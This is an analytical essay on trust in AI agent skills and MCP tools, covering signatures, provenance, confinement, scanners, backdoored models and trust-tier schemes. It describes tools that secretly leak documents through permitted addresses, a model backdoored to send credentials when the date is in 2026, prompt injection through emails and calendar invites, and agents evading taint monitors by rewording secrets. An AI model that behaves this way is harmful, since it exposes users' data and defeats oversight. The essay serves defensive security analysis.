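Suppose the pdf-processing skill passes every check. The signature is valid, the publisher is the expected one, the build record names the right repository, and the bill of materials lists no part with a known flaw. Concluding that the skill is safe to run still requires six premises, and the checks support some of them much better than others.

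### The six premises

1. The signature is valid for exactly these files.
2. The publisher, and nobody else, controlled the signing key or account.
3. The publisher meant no harm.
4. The build turned the source into these files faithfully.
5. The source contains no serious flaw.
6. The component behaves safely with this agent, this data and these permissions.

| Premise | Best available support | Where the support ends |
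|---|---|---|
| 1. Valid signature | Hash and signature check | Files the signature leaves out, and content the component fetches later |
| 2. Control of the key | Verified identity, second login factor, monitoring of the public log | A stolen account or a hijacked workflow |
| 3. Good intentions | Reputation, legal identity, a history of honest releases | A patient attacker, as in XZ Utils |
| 4. Faithful build | Build provenance, isolated builders, independent rebuilding | Code that enters the build by another route, as at TanStack |
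| 5. Sound source | Code review, source attestations, scans, an SBOM for known flaws | Flaws nobody has found yet |
| 6. Safe behaviour here | Testing and confinement | Conditions nobody tested or restricted |

Cryptography settles only the first premise. The second and fourth concern past events that a login service or build platform can record, and the records are as reliable as the service or platform that made them. The third concerns a person's intentions, and the fifth depends on how thoroughly someone has checked.

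The sixth premise can fail even if the other five are true. Suppose the PDF skill saves completed forms in a shared folder. This is convenient at home, but in a clinic it exposes patients' medical forms to everyone who can open the folder. The publisher meant well and the code works as intended. No record of the skill's origin could have revealed the problem, because it depends on where the skill is used.

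Doubts about the premises also add up. If each has a 99% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, then all six are true with probability 0.99⁶, or about 94%. Being certain of the signature premise would raise this only to about 95%. If the sixth premise has an 80% chance, the combined probability can't exceed 80%, however good the signatures are. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why further work on the best-supported premise adds little confidence in the conclusion.

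A missing premise doesn't make a component dangerous. Most unsigned skills from unknown authors are probably harmless, but a user can't conclude from a skill's origin that it is harmless.

*Agent Skill Security* (Badhe, Chung and Tiwari, 2026) submitted 35 malicious and 10 harmless skills to a simulated registry to test how well formal checks work on their own. Rules about signatures, publishers, hashes and version numbers, plus a search for a few risky code patterns, admitted about 53% of the malicious skills. A language model that compared each skill's description, permissions and instructions admitted about 43%. Using both cut this to about 8%, but the model rejected two of the ten harmless skills. The test is small, and the reported 52.9% and 7.9% are rough because they don't correspond to whole numbers of skills out of 35. Still, the results suggest that the rules and the model catch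 different attacks.

### Provenance as evidence

Provenance can make it more likely that a component is safe, but it doesn't prove it. How much more likely depends on how often malicious and harmless components have provenance. In the following invented example, 100 of 10,000 components are malicious, and provenance comes with 10% of the malicious components and 60% of the harmless ones.

| | Malicious | Harmless | Share malicious |
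|---|---|---|---|
| With provenance | 10 | 5,940 | 0.17% |
| Without provenance | 90 | 3,960 | 2.2% |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |

Writing *M* for malicious, *B* for harmless and *V* for "carries provenance", Bayes' theorem gives the same result for the first row:

P(*M* | *V*) = (0.10 × 0.01) / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.60 × 0.99) ≈ 0.0017

A user who installs only components with provenance cuts the risk to about a sixth of the average, but gives up 3,960 harmless components to avoid 90 malicious ones.

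Now suppose attackers start publishing through genuine pipelines, as they did at TanStack and Red Hat, and the share of malicious components with provenance rises from 10% to 60%. A component with provenance is then malicious with probability 1%, the same as any other, and the signal has lost all its value. The odds form makes the reason clear:

odds of malice after seeing provenance = odds before × P(*V* | *M*) / P(*V* | *B*)

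Only the last ratio matters. It is 0.10 / 0.60, or one sixth, in the first case and 1 in the second. If 90% of malicious components carried provenance, the probability would rise to 1.5%, and provenance would be a mild warning sign. This is plausible, since the source code released for the Mini Shai-Hulud worm adds provenance to infected packages to disguise them.

The ratio also depends on what the user checks. Far more malicious packages can show some valid provenance than can show provenance naming the expected repository and a protected branch, so the stricter check is stronger evidence. The probability that a package is malicious also depends on the starting rate. Koi's first audit of ClawHub found 12% of skills to be malicious. At that rate, with the original 10% and 60%, a skill with provenance would still have a 2.2% chance of being malicious.

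A rule that admits only components with provenance gives attackers a reason to obtain it. They won't all succeed, because taking over a project's workflow is usually harder than opening an account. But a registry that measures the ratio once and relies on it for years will probably overestimate the protection the rule provides. The calculation also covers only malice, so it treats a careless but honest publisher as harmless even if the component has a serious flaw.

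### A signed tool that leaked through a permitted address

Many organisations also confine components, which means enforcing limits from outside on the files, addresses and data a component can reach. If confinement works, the user can worry less about the publisher's intentions. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) tested a common form of confinement that restricts the addresses a tool may contact.

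The test tool was a validly signed MCP server that extracted text from scanned documents by sending them to an outside service. In a session of six calls, an agent handled personnel, board, finance and public documents. The policy let the outside service receive finance documents but not personnel or board documents. The tool extracted text as advertised, but hidden code kept documents from earlier calls and included them in a later request to the service.

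The researchers ran the tool under MCPGuard-Dynamic, a program from Meta that limits which files, programs and addresses an MCP tool can use. The tool leaked documents in all three trials under each of MCPGuard-Dynamic's seven configurations. But the four configurations that enforce limits in the operating system's kernel stopped a cruder attack, which contacted an address outside the permitted list.

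MCPGuard-Dynamic worked as designed, as Aun and colleagues acknowledge. It controls where a program may connect, but not which documents the program sends there. Users wrongly assumed that a permitted address would receive only permitted data.

### Isolation by data instead of by address

Aun and colleagues propose a defence that doesn't need to recognise hidden code. They call it germline execution, after the biological idea that nothing a body acquires during its life passes into the cells that form the next generation. It works as follows:

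1. The agent's platform verifies the signature and starts the tool in a clean process, the germline, which never receives user data.
2. For each call, a planning step groups the destinations by the data each may see. It uses the user's policy and doesn't read the documents.
3. The germline creates a fresh copy of itself for each group, and the copy receives only the data that group may see.
4. A trusted program called the broker handles all network requests. It sends a request to a destination only if the request comes from the copy assigned to that destination.
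5. The platform destroys the copies when the call ends.

Suppose a call involves an invoice and a salary sheet, and the outside service is allowed to receive only the invoice. The first copy receives the invoice and exchanges data with the service. The second receives both documents and prepares the result for the agent, but the broker never forwards this copy's requests to the service. Hidden code may run in either copy, but it can't send the salary sheet to the service because the only copy that can reach the service never receives the sheet.

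In the formal version, each item *x* has a set of labels ℓ(*x*), such as {finance}, and each destination *d* has a clearance *c*(*d*), the set of labels it may see. If *X* is the set of items in a call, the destination's view is

*V*(*d*) = { *x* ∈ *X* : ℓ(*x*) ⊆ *c*(*d*) }

Aun and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the requests that reach *d* do not depend on the contents of any item outside *V*(*d*). This holds for every signed release, including one that an attacker wrote with full knowledge of the defence.

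They also ran 51 attack cases three times each, or 153 runs, under six kinds of protection. Every release had a valid signature.

| Protection | Runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Signature and pinned key | 114 (74.5%) |
| The same, with sensitivity labels on the tool's outputs | 108 (70.6%) |
| The same, with limits on files and addresses | 51 (33.3%) |
| The same, with a fresh process for every call | 15 (9.8%) |
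| Germline execution without separate copies for each group | 9 (5.9%) |
| Full germline execution | 0 |

The first row shows that a valid signature gives no protection against a publisher who wants to leak data. Signature checking blocked none of the releases, so the 39 runs without a leak were those in which the hidden code had no opportunity to leak data. In six of the 114 leaks, the agent itself passed on protected data, and it would have done the same with a tool without hidden code.

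The zero in the last row calls for some caution, because the same team designed the attacks and the defence, and the 153 runs repeat only 51 different cases. A leak counted only if a detector found marked test data at a destination that should not have it, although the proof covers data disguised in any way. The team also had a language model generate 91 further working attacks. An address list would have stopped the 71 that contacted an attacker's own server, but none of the 20 that used a permitted server. Germline execution leaked in none of the 91. This makes it less likely that the result depends on a few hand-written cases, but outside attackers have not yet tested the defence.

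The proof assumes that the operating system's kernel, the broker and the user's policy are correct, that the copies have no hidden channel between them, and that the germline contains no user data. It treats the names and arguments of calls as public, so it doesn't protect a password that an agent types into an argument. It also leaves out the timing of requests, which can carry information.

Remote tools are harder to handle because the user can't copy a program that runs on someone else's server. The system instead treats every reply as if it contained the most sensitive data that server may see. This is safe but overcautious. In one test, it blocked three legitimate public posts, while ordinary labels blocked one.

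The defence also protects only against leaks. A tool that deletes files or sends a harmful command to a permitted service stays within the rules. The blind copies in postmark-mcp would probably have got through too, because the mail service is allowed to receive the email and the extra recipient is part of the request.

The computing overhead is modest. A call that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds, and one that needed three took 97 milliseconds. Four official MCP servers gave the same results as before without any changes to their code. The larger burden is on the people who must label the data and decide what each destination may see, and a wrong label removes the protection for that item.

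To prevent leaks, this kind of confinement relies on assumptions about the user's own computer and policy instead of premises 2 to 5. This is better for most organisations, since they can inspect their own policy but not a stranger's intentions. The signature matters less, but it still identifies the exact release that misbehaved, so other users can block it.

### Dangerous patterns in published skills

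Evidence about what components do supports the last two premises more directly than any record of origin. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025 and analysed 31,132 of them after removing duplicates, near-empty skills and those whose repositories had disappeared. Its program, SkillScan, searches for suspicious code and text, then uses a language model to judge the candidates. SkillScan flagged 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of those analysed.

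| Most serious pattern in the skill | Example | Skills | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High severity | Hidden instructions, deliberately obscured code | 1,619 | 5.2% |
| Medium severity | Sending data to a fixed outside address | 2,522 | 8.1% |
| Low severity | Packages without a fixed version | 3,985 | 12.8% |

The 26.1% includes more than malicious skills, because Liu and colleagues use "vulnerability" for deliberate malice, careless code and patterns that could cause harm even if nobody intended it. Almost half of the flagged skills had only low-severity patterns. High severity doesn't establish malice either, since the researchers examined the 87 highest-risk skills by hand and found clear signs of malicious intent in 23. They also ran 25 skills that SkillScan had flagged with high confidence, and 72% behaved in an exploitable way.

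To measure SkillScan's accuracy, two experts labelled 200 skills and found vulnerabilities in 63. SkillScan found 52 of these, missed 11 and wrongly flagged 8 others, so its precision was 87% and its recall 83%. The 11 it missed included harmful instructions in innocent-sounding language and code that activates only under certain conditions, which are the methods a careful attacker would choose. The recall was measured mostly on careless authors' skills, so it probably overstates how well SkillScan finds deliberate attacks.

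The survey also provides a rough test of whether reputation indicates safety. SkillScan flagged 35.2% of skills from repositories with more than 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and 46.1% of skills from less popular ones. It flagged 41.4% of skills from repositories changed in the previous 90 days and 43.7% of skills from the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. All four rates exceed the overall 26.1%, so they must come from a subset of the skills. Still, popularity seems to be weak evidence of safety, and recent activity hardly any.

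### When scanners disagree

A registry can sign a scan result and attach it to a skill, but the result depends heavily on the scanner. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills as they stood on 31 May 2026. The team includes staff from the OpenClaw Foundation and from NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners.

| Scanner | What it examines | Skills flagged |
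|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | Bundled files, using about 70 antivirus and reputation services | 5,225 (7.7%) |
| Static analysis | Risky patterns in code and text | 4,434 (6.6%) |
| SkillSpector | Instructions and requested permissions, partly using a language model | 32,856 (48.7%) |

Between them, the three scanners flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the marketplace. Of these, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and 468, or 0.69% of the marketplace, were flagged by all three.

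Some of this disagreement arises because SkillSpector flags far more skills than VirusTotal. Even if it flagged every skill that VirusTotal does, their overlap, as a share of all the skills either one flags, could not exceed 16%. The actual figure was 9.4%. VirusTotal and the static analysis are a fairer comparison because they flag similar numbers, and their overlap was only 6.5%. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was below 0.09 for every pair.

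The scanners differ because they look for different things. ClawHub combines their results with other information, and a language model then gives each skill a verdict. The model called 206 skills malicious. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these and SkillSpector only 14, although SkillSpector had flagged three quarters of the skills with a "suspicious" verdict. No scanner had flagged 50 of the malicious ones, which ClawHub judged on provenance, metadata and moderation history. A policy that required only a clean SkillSpector result would have let through nearly all the skills ClawHub considered malicious.

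The data can't show which scanner is right, because the verdicts are also automated. "Malicious" also covers some breaches of ClawHub's policy. One skill received that verdict for openly promoting ways to evade websites' bot defences, which might not harm the person who installs it.

One case shows the difference between premise 3 and premise 5. A known OpenClaw maintainer published a skill for controlling Roku television devices. The skill was genuine, but it accepted commands through Telegram and a local channel without clear access controls or adequate disclosure, and ClawHub rated it suspicious. Koc and colleagues attribute the rating to poor disclosure rather than malice. A trust policy based on the maintainer's name would have admitted the skill, and anyone who could reach those channels might have been able to control the devices.

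Scanning is even weaker against deliberate concealment. Aun and colleagues disguised the hidden code in the 52 signed releases that contained it, and a scan then flagged one release. A short trial run with decoy data flagged 28. The releases it missed included some whose hidden code ran only on a later call or with a particular document.

### What SkillFortify proves

SkillFortify, the analysis program by Bhardwaj, aims at something stronger than a search for known bad patterns. It comes with a mathematical proof that a skill which passes stays within its declared permissions. For each of eight resources, such as files, the network and the command line, it ranks access on a scale:

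none < read < write < admin

Let *D*(*r*) be the access to resource *r* that the skill declares and *I*(*r*) the access the program infers from the skill's files. The program reports no violation if *I*(*r*) ≤ *D*(*r*) for every resource. The theorem then states that any access at level *a* that the running skill makes to *r* satisfies

*a* ≤ *I*(*r*) ≤ *D*(*r*)

The program checks the second inequality directly. The first requires that the program never underestimate what a skill does, and Bhardwaj proves this only for operations the program can extract from the files. The theorem doesn't cover operations where a skill assembles a command while running or reads an address from another file, or anything a language model decides to do after reading the instructions.

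Even within its scope, the theorem does not establish what a skill does with the access it declares. A skill that declares permission to read files and write to the network will pass, and those two permissions are enough to leak every file it can read. The current version analyses skills only before installation. The paper specifies a system that would enforce the limits at run time but leaves building it to later work.

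Of the 20 malicious skills that SkillFortify missed in its test, 12 relied on deceptive names. Eight exploited the names of private packages, and SkillFortify caught none of this kind. The other four imitated well-known skills. A skill's own files don't show that its name resembles another, but a check on the publisher might, so evidence of origin can fill this gap in the analysis of behaviour.

The lack of false alarms in that test is less informative because a program generated the harmless skills to contain nothing suspicious. Bhardwaj acknowledges that real skills, which often run commands and use the network for good reasons, would be a harder test, and that the theorem doesn't explain the result. The paper also reports that adding an analysis of how data flows from sensitive sources to outside addresses caught no malicious skills that pattern matching had missed.

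### Signed models with hidden behaviour

A reviewer can at least read a skill, but nobody can tell from the billions of numbers in a language model what it will do in every situation. A valid signature on a model covers any behaviour the model learned in training, including harmful behaviour.

*SilentCall* (2026) demonstrates the problem with an openly downloadable agent model. Its developers trained it to work normally unless the system date falls in 2026, when it makes one extra tool call that sends credentials to an outsider. Hidden behaviour like this is called a backdoor, and the condition that activates it is called the trigger. A date is an ordinary part of an agent's context, so a filter on incoming text can't remove the trigger unless someone already knows what it is.

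Ordinary testing finds a backdoor only if a test happens to meet the trigger. If a share *q* of possible test inputs does so, the probability that *n* independent tests include at least one is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If one input in a thousand meets the trigger, 500 tests have a 39% chance of including such an input. If the trigger is a date in 2026 and everyone tests the model in 2025, *q*, the chance that a test meets the trigger, is zero, and more tests of the same kind don't help. Testers can vary the date once they think of it, but an attacker can choose from many other ordinary conditions.

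Researchers have therefore tried to detect backdoors without knowing the trigger. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares the meaning of a model's answers with that of known safe answers. It reports 92.5% accuracy and no false alarms, so all its errors were missed backdoors. The method is based on answers, so it may not work in a case like *SilentCall*, where the answer can stay normal while an extra tool call does the harm.

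The scanner in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) also examines the model's weights and internal activity. It labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored". It labelled the fifth and all 17 clean models "suspicious", so no model got a clean result. The "backdoored" label was therefore reliable in this test, but the "suspicious" label was of little use because 17 of the 18 models that received it were clean. The scanner was developed on the same 22 models, so it may perform worse on new ones.

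For now, a user can't confirm that a signed model is free of backdoors. Limits on the model's actions are more dependable because they work even if no one finds the trigger for a backdoor. *SilentCall* checks the model's tool calls at run time, without needing the weights or training data. If the harness never lets stored credentials reach an outside address, a tool call that tries to send them there fails, whatever caused it.

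### Harmless tools that are dangerous together

Safe behaviour also depends on what else the agent has loaded, as with Willison's "lethal trifecta". Acharya and Gupta (2026), in *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents*, give a case with only two tools, one that reads files and another that sends email. Neither is malicious, but an attacker who can influence the agent can use them together to leak a confidential file. In symbols,

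safe(*a*) and safe(*b*) do not imply safe(*a* with *b*)

Both publishers may be honest, both builds faithful and both bills of materials complete, but no signature or attestation covers the two tools together because no publisher released them as a pair. The person who connected them to one agent created the combination, often without thinking of it as a security decision.

Reviewing every combination of tools soon becomes impractical. An agent with *n* tools has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 190 for 20 tools. Some leaks also need three or more tools. SkillFortify analyses one skill at a time, and Bhardwaj leaves combinations to future work.

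An alternative is to follow the data while the agent runs. Badhe and colleagues built a monitor that marks the output of sensitive tools, such as one that reads protected files. If another tool processes marked data, its output gets the mark too, and the monitor blocks any attempt to email it. They tested it on 50 sequences in which individually harmless skills combined to leak data. All 50 leaked without the monitor and none with it.

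The monitor failed in all of another 50 cases, in which the language model reworded the secret itself instead of passing it through a tool. The monitor works by recognising marked text, and the rewording left none. All these tests used four simulated tools and fixed sequences of steps, so they show that the monitor follows its rules but not how often real agents leak data in this way.

Germline execution addresses part of the problem. Aun and colleagues tested two cooperating signed servers, one of which left data for the other to send. The servers leaked data in all three trials under every conventional protection, including a fresh process for each call, and in none under germline execution. But the proof doesn't cover secrets that the agent's model rewords and passes on as ordinary arguments, because arguments count as public.

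A stricter monitor could treat everything the model writes after reading a secret as secret. This would stop the model from leaking the secret by rewording it, but an agent that had opened one confidential file could email almost no one for the rest of the session. It is often simpler to give the file reader and the email tool to separate agents, as long as the agents can't pass the file's contents to each other.

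## Trust tiers: turning signals into levels and permissions

An organisation whose agents use hundreds of components can't analyse every combination of them before every task. It needs a rule for turning the available evidence into a decision, usually a set of trust tiers. Published schemes differ in what evidence they use, how they combine it, and whether a low tier leads to any restrictions.

### Evidence and harm

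A risk-proportionate policy weighs the strength of the evidence about a component against the harm the component could do. Let *p* be the probability that the component fails badly, through malice or a serious flaw, and *h* the loss that would follow. The policy grants a permission only if

*p* × *h* ≤ *L*

where *L* is the largest expected loss the organisation will accept in return for the component's usefulness. Reviews, provenance and other signals bear on *p*. The permissions determine *h*.

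Suppose a scheduling component has a 1% chance of failing badly within a year, and its owner would accept an expected loss of $20. All the figures are invented.

| Permission | Loss if it fails | Expected loss | Highest acceptable *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | $300 | $3 | 6.7% |
| Make payments | $40,000 | $400 | 0.05% |
| Make payments, capped at $1,000 in total | $1,000 | $10 | 2% |

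The evidence is the same in every row. The component is acceptable for reading the calendar, and would be even if it were six times as likely to fail. It isn't acceptable for unlimited payments, and better evidence of its origin would hardly change that, because halving *p* still leaves an expected loss of $200. Capping payments cuts the expected loss from $400 to $10 without any new evidence about the publisher.

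The risk of granting one permission also depends on the others. If the agent can make payments too, an attacker could use a calendar invitation to ask it for money, and the loss from reading the calendar would no longer be $300.

For the worst harms, a fixed limit is safer than an expected-loss calculation, because nobody knows *p* precisely and an average can hide a loss that the organisation could not survive. Estimates of the share of malicious skills on ClawHub, for example, ranged from 2% to 17%. A small firm might also reasonably refuse a 0.05% chance of losing $40,000, even though the expected loss is only $20.

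### Gates, tiers and labels

Xu and Yan (2026), in *Agent Skills for Large Language Models*, propose four gates for checking a skill. Static analysis looks for known bad patterns and risky dependencies. A language model compares the skill's stated purpose with its instructions. Next, the skill runs in a sandbox, a closed test environment that records its actions. Finally, a program compares those actions with the permissions the skill declares. The gates a skill has passed, along with human review, determine its tier.

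| Tier | Evidence required | What the skill may do |
|---|---|---|
| T1, unvetted | Static analysis | Supply instructions, with no access to tools |
| T2, community-reviewed | Static analysis, language-model check, community audit | Use read-only tools with the user's confirmation, but run no code |
| T3, organisation-vetted | Static analysis, language-model check, sandbox, administrator's approval | Use declared tools and some files, but no network |
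| T4, vendor-certified | All four gates and the vendor's review | Use all tools, run code, use the network |

The scheme's main strength is that it requires evidence about behaviour as well as origin, but its weakness is that a single tier sets all of a component's permissions. A skill that looks up the weather needs the network, so it has to reach T4, where it also gains access to every tool. Because T4 components have few limits left, an attacker gains the most by taking over the publisher of one, unless repeated checks on the new version catch the change. Declared behaviour is also compared with actual behaviour only for T4, so at T3 the harness enforces a list of declared tools that nobody has checked against what the skill does.

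The paper is also inconsistent about T1. According to the diagram and one passage, the agent receives an unvetted skill's instructions, but according to a later passage, it receives only the skill's name and description. Xu and Yan present the whole framework as a proposal that nobody has yet validated.

Jiang and colleagues propose tiers that centre on the difference between reading a skill's instructions and acting on them. At Tier 1 the agent sees only the skill's name and description. At Tier 2 it reads the instructions. At Tier 3 it can act on them, either in a sandbox or with the user's approval for each action, and at Tier 4 it acts without asking, within preset limits. Untrusted skills start at Tier 1 and need verified provenance to move higher.

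Tier 2 protects the user only if the harness blocks tool use while the model reads a skill's instructions, because the model may otherwise follow them with tools it already has. Jiang and colleagues say that without such a block, Tier 2 amounts to Tier 3. They also want the harness to control every change of tier, because a skill's description could persuade the model to load the rest of the skill.

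The registry in *Skilldex* (Saha and Hemanth, 2026) labels Anthropic's official skills "verified" and all others "community", and neither label blocks an installation. Saha and Hemanth argue that blocking would override users' choices and discourage adoption, and that star ratings and promotion ladders lose their meaning as publishers learn to game them. Two labels with a fixed boundary are harder to manipulate than ratings or ladders.

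Skilldex's trust label never blocks an installation, so it protects users only if someone reads it, and Skilldex also lets agents install skills without the user typing a command. The label isn't tied to particular files, because the registry stores only a link to GitHub and installation fetches whatever is there at the time. If an attacker changed an official skill's repository, users would receive the altered files under the "verified" label.

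### Limits on what a signer may vouch for

Tier schemes also have to decide who may assign a level. In the scheme for admitting tool servers that Metere describes, each server presents a signed claim about how sensitive the data it receives may be. The operator's list of accepted keys records which levels each signer may vouch for. The harness admits the server only if

required level ≤ claimed level, and the signer may vouch for the claimed level

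The default levels start with public, internal, confidential and restricted. Suppose a signer may vouch only for public and internal data but signs a claim that a server may receive confidential documents. The signature is valid, but the harness rejects the claim because it exceeds the signer's authority. A stolen key therefore does less damage if its signer has little authority.

The software has a hardened version, which refuses a server that fails the check, and an open version, which issues a warning and lets the operator's program continue. Some well-known servers are exempt from the check because they publish no signed claim. To connect to Google's Gmail server, the software relies on a bundled, signed connector and a fixed list of permitted tools. The list includes searching messages and writing drafts but not deleting the mailbox, so the harness refuses if a hostile email leads the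 model to try that. For such servers, the software limits the possible harm without adding evidence about the server itself.

Metere's scheme for signed skills uses levels to decide when a person must approve an action. Metere distinguishes reversible actions, such as a file change that the harness can undo, from irreversible ones, such as an email or a payment. The levels are:

- **Unverified:** a person approves every irreversible action.
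- **Declared:** an authorised signer has examined the skill and vouches for its list of permissions. The harness approves irreversible actions on that list automatically.
- **Tested:** the skill has also passed a set of simulated attacks, and the harness keeps checking its actions against the log.
- **Formal:** a program has proved that the skill stays within its permissions, which Metere calls an aspiration for now.

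People who see a prompt for every action soon approve them all without reading, which is the argument for automatic approval. But automatic approval also means that one signer's examination can be enough to allow unattended payments. An operator could keep the possible loss small by specifying an amount in the payment permission, which the scheme allows.

*The Agentic Company OS* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) addresses this by requiring human approval for some actions at every level, including legal commitments, hiring decisions and large refunds. The levels are "shadow", where the agent only drafts actions, "assist", where a person approves each one, "autonomous-sampled", where a person checks some afterwards, and "full". Each skill has its own level, so a sales agent might assess customers freely but only draft contracts. Of these designs, it comes closest to weighing evidence and harm separately,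 although nobody has tested it in practice.

The schemes can treat the same skill very differently. Suppose an outside author publishes a skill called pdf-processing. It passes a static scan, a language-model check and a community audit, but nobody has run it in a sandbox.

| Scheme | What happens to the skill |
|---|---|
| Xu and Yan | T2: the agent may read files with confirmation, but can't run the form-filling script |
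| Jiang and colleagues | Starts at Tier 1; after verified provenance and a decision to raise it, the script can run under supervision |
| Skilldex | Gets the "community" label and installs normally |
| Metere's skill scheme | Loads only if an accepted key signed it; if unverified, every irreversible action needs approval |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Whatever level a person assigns |

A user who learns that a skill is "tier 2" therefore knows very little without also knowing the scheme.

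### SkillFortify's trust score

SkillFortify, the analysis program by Bhardwaj, calculates a level from four signals. Each runs from 0 to 1.

| Signal | Score of 0 | Score of 1 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance, *P* | Unsigned and anonymous | Signed by an organisation, with verified identity and reproducible builds | 0.3 |
| Behaviour, *B* | Static analysis finds a critical violation | Static analysis finds nothing | 0.3 |
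| Community, *C* | New, with no users | Mature and widely used, with no reported problems | 0.2 |
| History, *H* | Past security incidents | Clean record | 0.2 |

A skill's own score is the weighted sum

*T* = 0.3*P* + 0.3*B* + 0.2*C* + 0.2*H*

The program multiplies this by the score of the weakest dependency, direct or indirect, and reduces the result for each day *t* since the skill's last update:

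final score = *T* × (lowest *T* among dependencies) × e^(−0.01*t*)

For a skill without dependencies, the calculation omits the middle factor. A final score below 0.25 gives level L0 ("unsigned"), a score from 0.25 to below 0.50 gives L1 ("signed"), one from 0.50 to below 0.75 gives L2 ("community verified"), and one of 0.75 or more gives L3 ("formally verified").

| Skill | Calculation | Level |
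|---|---|---|
| Own score 0.9, weakest dependency 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | L2 |
| The same skill after 69 days without an update | 0.54 × 0.50 ≈ 0.27 | L1 |
| Fails behavioural analysis outright, perfect otherwise | 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.70 | L2 |
| Unsigned, new and unused, with a clean scan and record | 0 + 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.50 | L2 |
| Perfect on every signal, 139 days without an update | 1 × 0.249 ≈ 0.25, just under the cut-off | L0 |

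The level names don't fit several of these cases. If a new skill's empty record counts as clean, the fourth skill is "community verified" though it has no community. The last is "unsigned" although its signature is still valid. The third skill is the most worrying, because it would satisfy the paper's own example of a policy, in which a company requires L2 for its production agents. A skill can also reach "formally verified" with a behaviour score of only 0.17 if its other signals are perfect.

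The program is stricter about dependencies, but its method has gaps. It multiplies the publisher and dependency scores, so a strong publisher can't compensate for a weak dependency. However, twenty dependencies at 0.6 lower the score no more than one does, although they give an attacker more targets. Decay also depends only on when the skill itself was last updated, so a skill released today loses nothing through decay even if it relies on a package abandoned years ago.

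Small changes in the weights can move a skill to another level. Bhardwaj recalculated the scores of ten simulated skills with 100 random sets of weights, and the typical spread was 13% of a skill's average score. For a skill at 0.54, a decrease of that size gives 0.47, which is L1. The paper also reports a spread of at least 25% for skills with mixed signals, which conflicts with its stated maximum of 17%, so the exact sensitivity is uncertain.

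### Whether the software corrects the score

SkillFortify has a way to stop a skill that fails its analysis, separate from its trust levels. According to the documentation for version 0.1.0, its commands return an error code when they find a security problem. An automated build that stops on errors would therefore reject the third skill in the table, whatever its trust level. A person or program that reads only the level would still see L2. Neither that documentation nor the documentation for version 0.4.2 describes a rule that lowers the level after a failed analysis.

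The documentation for the earlier version also disagrees with the paper. Its sample output shows a skill with a behaviour score of 1 and scores of 0.5 on the other signals. The paper's weights give

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.65

which is L2, but the sample shows 0.750 and "formally verified". The figure would be right if behaviour had a weight of 0.5. Even then, a skill that failed behavioural analysis and was perfect otherwise would score 0.50, which is still L2. Raising the weight of behaviour a little further would fix this case but not the general problem, since lesser failures could still hide behind good scores elsewhere.

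### Weighted sums or mandatory gates

A weighted sum lets one kind of evidence compensate for another. This is reasonable when the signals are rough measures of the same thing, as when an employer averages several interviewers' marks. It is harder to defend when one signal shows that a skill steals passwords and another shows that it is popular, because popularity doesn't make the theft less likely.

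Attackers can also choose which signals to improve, and will start with the easiest. Jiang and colleagues report that 4,000 fake downloads pushed a skill called "What Would Elon Do" to the top of ClawHub's rankings, although it contained nine vulnerabilities, two of them critical. When signals are combined in a weighted sum, fake popularity can offset a bad scan result.

Bhardwaj's main argument for the trust score is a proof that positive evidence never lowers it, so authors always have a reason to sign their work or fix flaws. This property is useful, but mandatory gates have it too, so the proof is no reason to prefer a sum to gates. For example, if a rule sets the score to zero whenever static analysis finds a critical violation, fixing the violation can only raise the score.

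The better argument for sums is that gates turn uncertain evidence into flat refusals. Suppose each of four independent checks wrongly rejects 10% of harmless skills. The share they reject between them is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

Real scanners can be much worse. SkillSpector flagged nearly half of ClawHub, so a gate that required a clean scan from it would exclude most of what users want, along with some of what they should avoid. Multiplying the four signals instead of adding them would have a similar effect, because every new skill has a community score of zero.

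A sensible scheme rejects a component outright for only a few failures, which no other signal should outweigh. These include an invalid signature, the wrong publisher, confirmed malware and an action outside the declared permissions. Weaker signals, such as age and popularity, can then help users choose among the remaining components.

Some commercial and public scoring tools already combine the approaches. Palo Alto Networks' Cortex Cloud gives an artifact a trust score of zero if it contains any malicious package. If Cortex Cloud can't trace the artifact from its source code to where it runs, it shows "Not Calculated" instead of a low number, which sensibly separates missing evidence from bad evidence. SkillBench grades skills on six weighted dimensions but fails any skill that matches a known malicious one. These gates catch only malware that someone has already identified, so a new attack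 would still go through to the weighted score.

Keeping signals separate can also prevent misreadings. HOL's *Trust provenance guide* describes a scanner that reports quality and trust evidence separately, so that a package doesn't look safe just because its metadata is tidy.

Metere also objects that continuous scores might let an agent argue its way to slightly more permission, step by step. Fixed levels require a decision that someone can record and reverse. SkillFortify also converts its scores to fixed levels, but a skill scoring 0.501 gets L2 and one scoring 0.499 gets L1, and the evidence can't support such a fine distinction.

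### Promotion and demotion

Several schemes raise a component's level after a period of good behaviour. Xu and Yan promote skills with clean records, and Jiang and colleagues would move a skill from supervised to autonomous execution after it has worked reliably several times.

Clean runs are weaker evidence than they seem, for the same reason that ordinary tests can miss a model's hidden trigger. A component that misbehaves in 3% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 100 runs without a problem. Ruling out a rate of one in 2,000 with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 clean runs. These calculations also assume that the runs are independent and that the misbehavior isn't deliberately timed. An attacker can wait until the component is promoted to a higher tier, much as Jia Tan waited for release rights at XZ Utils, and can learn from a scheme's published rules how long to wait.

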